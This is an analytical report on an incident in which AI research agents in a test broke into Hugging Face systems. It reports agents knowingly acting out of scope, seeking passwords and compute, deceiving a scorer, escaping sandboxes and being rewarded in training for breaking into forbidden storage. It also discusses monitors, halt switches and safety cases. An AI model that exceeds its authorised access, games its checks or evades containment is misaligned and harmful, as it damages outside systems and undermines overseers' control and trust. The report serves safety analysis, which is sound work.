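| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
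|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain passwords or shared computing resources | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysis didn't list self-preservation among the reasons. The posts about termination on the German wiki come closest, but their writers were trying to preserve information that other agents could use after the writers were gone. Neither OpenAI's report nor the METR investigation describes an agent copying its own weights out.

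These findings depend on what the agents wrote while they worked. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warning that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

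### Instrumental reasoning or poor infrastructure

Some observers think these incidents confirm the argument that began with Omohundro. Writing about OpenAI's long-running research model in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi described models that use "early forms of instrumental convergence" to finish a task, even when this means getting around their instructions. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought passwords or computing resources, which are useful for many goals. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

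Others attributed the attack more to the tests than to the models. When OpenAI disclosed it, Komaitis (2026) wrote in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that the debate about alignment and containment risked missing the most important lesson. Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. OpenAI described a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. It had also removed the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they had a finished product's standing instructions and software.

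The transcripts show that agents knew they were acting outside their task when they attacked Hugging Face. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused.

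The investigators found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none did. One noted that it had no user to notify. A tool for reporting problems, like the one Anthropic tried in its Siren test, might have given such an agent a better option.

Training may explain why the agents reasoned in this way. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards during training for going outside their tasks. For example, one model had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. Attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common as training went on. Poor infrastructure therefore left holes for the agents to find, and it also meant that they were given tasks they could complete only by going outside the rules and were rewarded when they did.

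This makes the two explanations hard to separate. A model that has often earned rewards by looking for passwords may look for them without working out how they would help. Many agents did lack a clear idea of what they would gain from Hugging Face, and 44 of the 100 were partly just exploring. Their behaviour looks more like the mistake that Marklund and colleagues described, in which training leads a system to value a means as an end, than like the careful planning of Omohundro's chess robot. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the agents could also have been making reasonable guesses about where to find useful information.

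Better infrastructure would have prevented much of the harm, whatever the agents' motives. The sandboxes all relied on one server, so a single fault could defeat thousands of them at once. Turchin had calculated that several layers would rarely fail together, but he assumed that they failed independently, and these didn't. The server also let agents in one test leave messages and keys for agents in another. Babcock and colleagues had said in 2016 that a container must prevent this.

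### Pauses, alarms and a central switch

OpenAI responded first by shutting down the research model and its derivatives in July and pausing some of its other training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety concerns. The company said the new measures weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own rules required a pause at that level.

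Anthropic argued that it didn't need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Safeguards that work are better than a pause, but OpenAI's September escape shows how hard it is to know that they work. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its sandboxes and still missed a gap.

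In August OpenAI set out a plan to isolate risky programs more strictly and to have AI monitors read its models' reasoning as they work. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and they should pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly and mostly tried to deceive the scorer rather than people. But staff had already received an alarm in June and let the test continue, so the rule to pause when in doubt may matter more than the monitors.

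After the September escape, OpenAI took further precautions. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company training its most advanced models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. This testing is better suited to finding gaps than occasional human inspection, but it also gives those models practice at escaping, and a model might not report every weakness it finds.

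A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This would have made a modest difference in July, when most of the delay came from people not knowing they needed to give the order. It could matter much more during an attack by an agent, since agents at Hugging Face took over several systems in half a day.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Developers must write down the assumptions a safety case relies on, such as that separate tests can't communicate, so that somebody can check them. The safety case can still be wrong if nobody thinks to list an assumption that turns out to be false.

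The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. METR also wants them to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work. METR's investigation of the July attack didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only detailed account of that comes from OpenAI.

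### Whether an internal model is a safe model

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

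Keeping a model internal does prevent strangers from using it to commit crimes, and the company can switch it off more easily because fewer people depend on it. But the July attack strongly supports Anthropic's point. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and only a small number of its staff used it. It reached the outside world from a test, without the safeguards that customers' models have.

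An internal model also runs close to the computers its developers use to build and test other models. On 19 July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, including passwords for other services. A company that used its strongest model only for its own research would probably give it more access to such systems, because the model would be less useful without that access. The company would still have to test the model's abilities with its safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing with ExploitGym.
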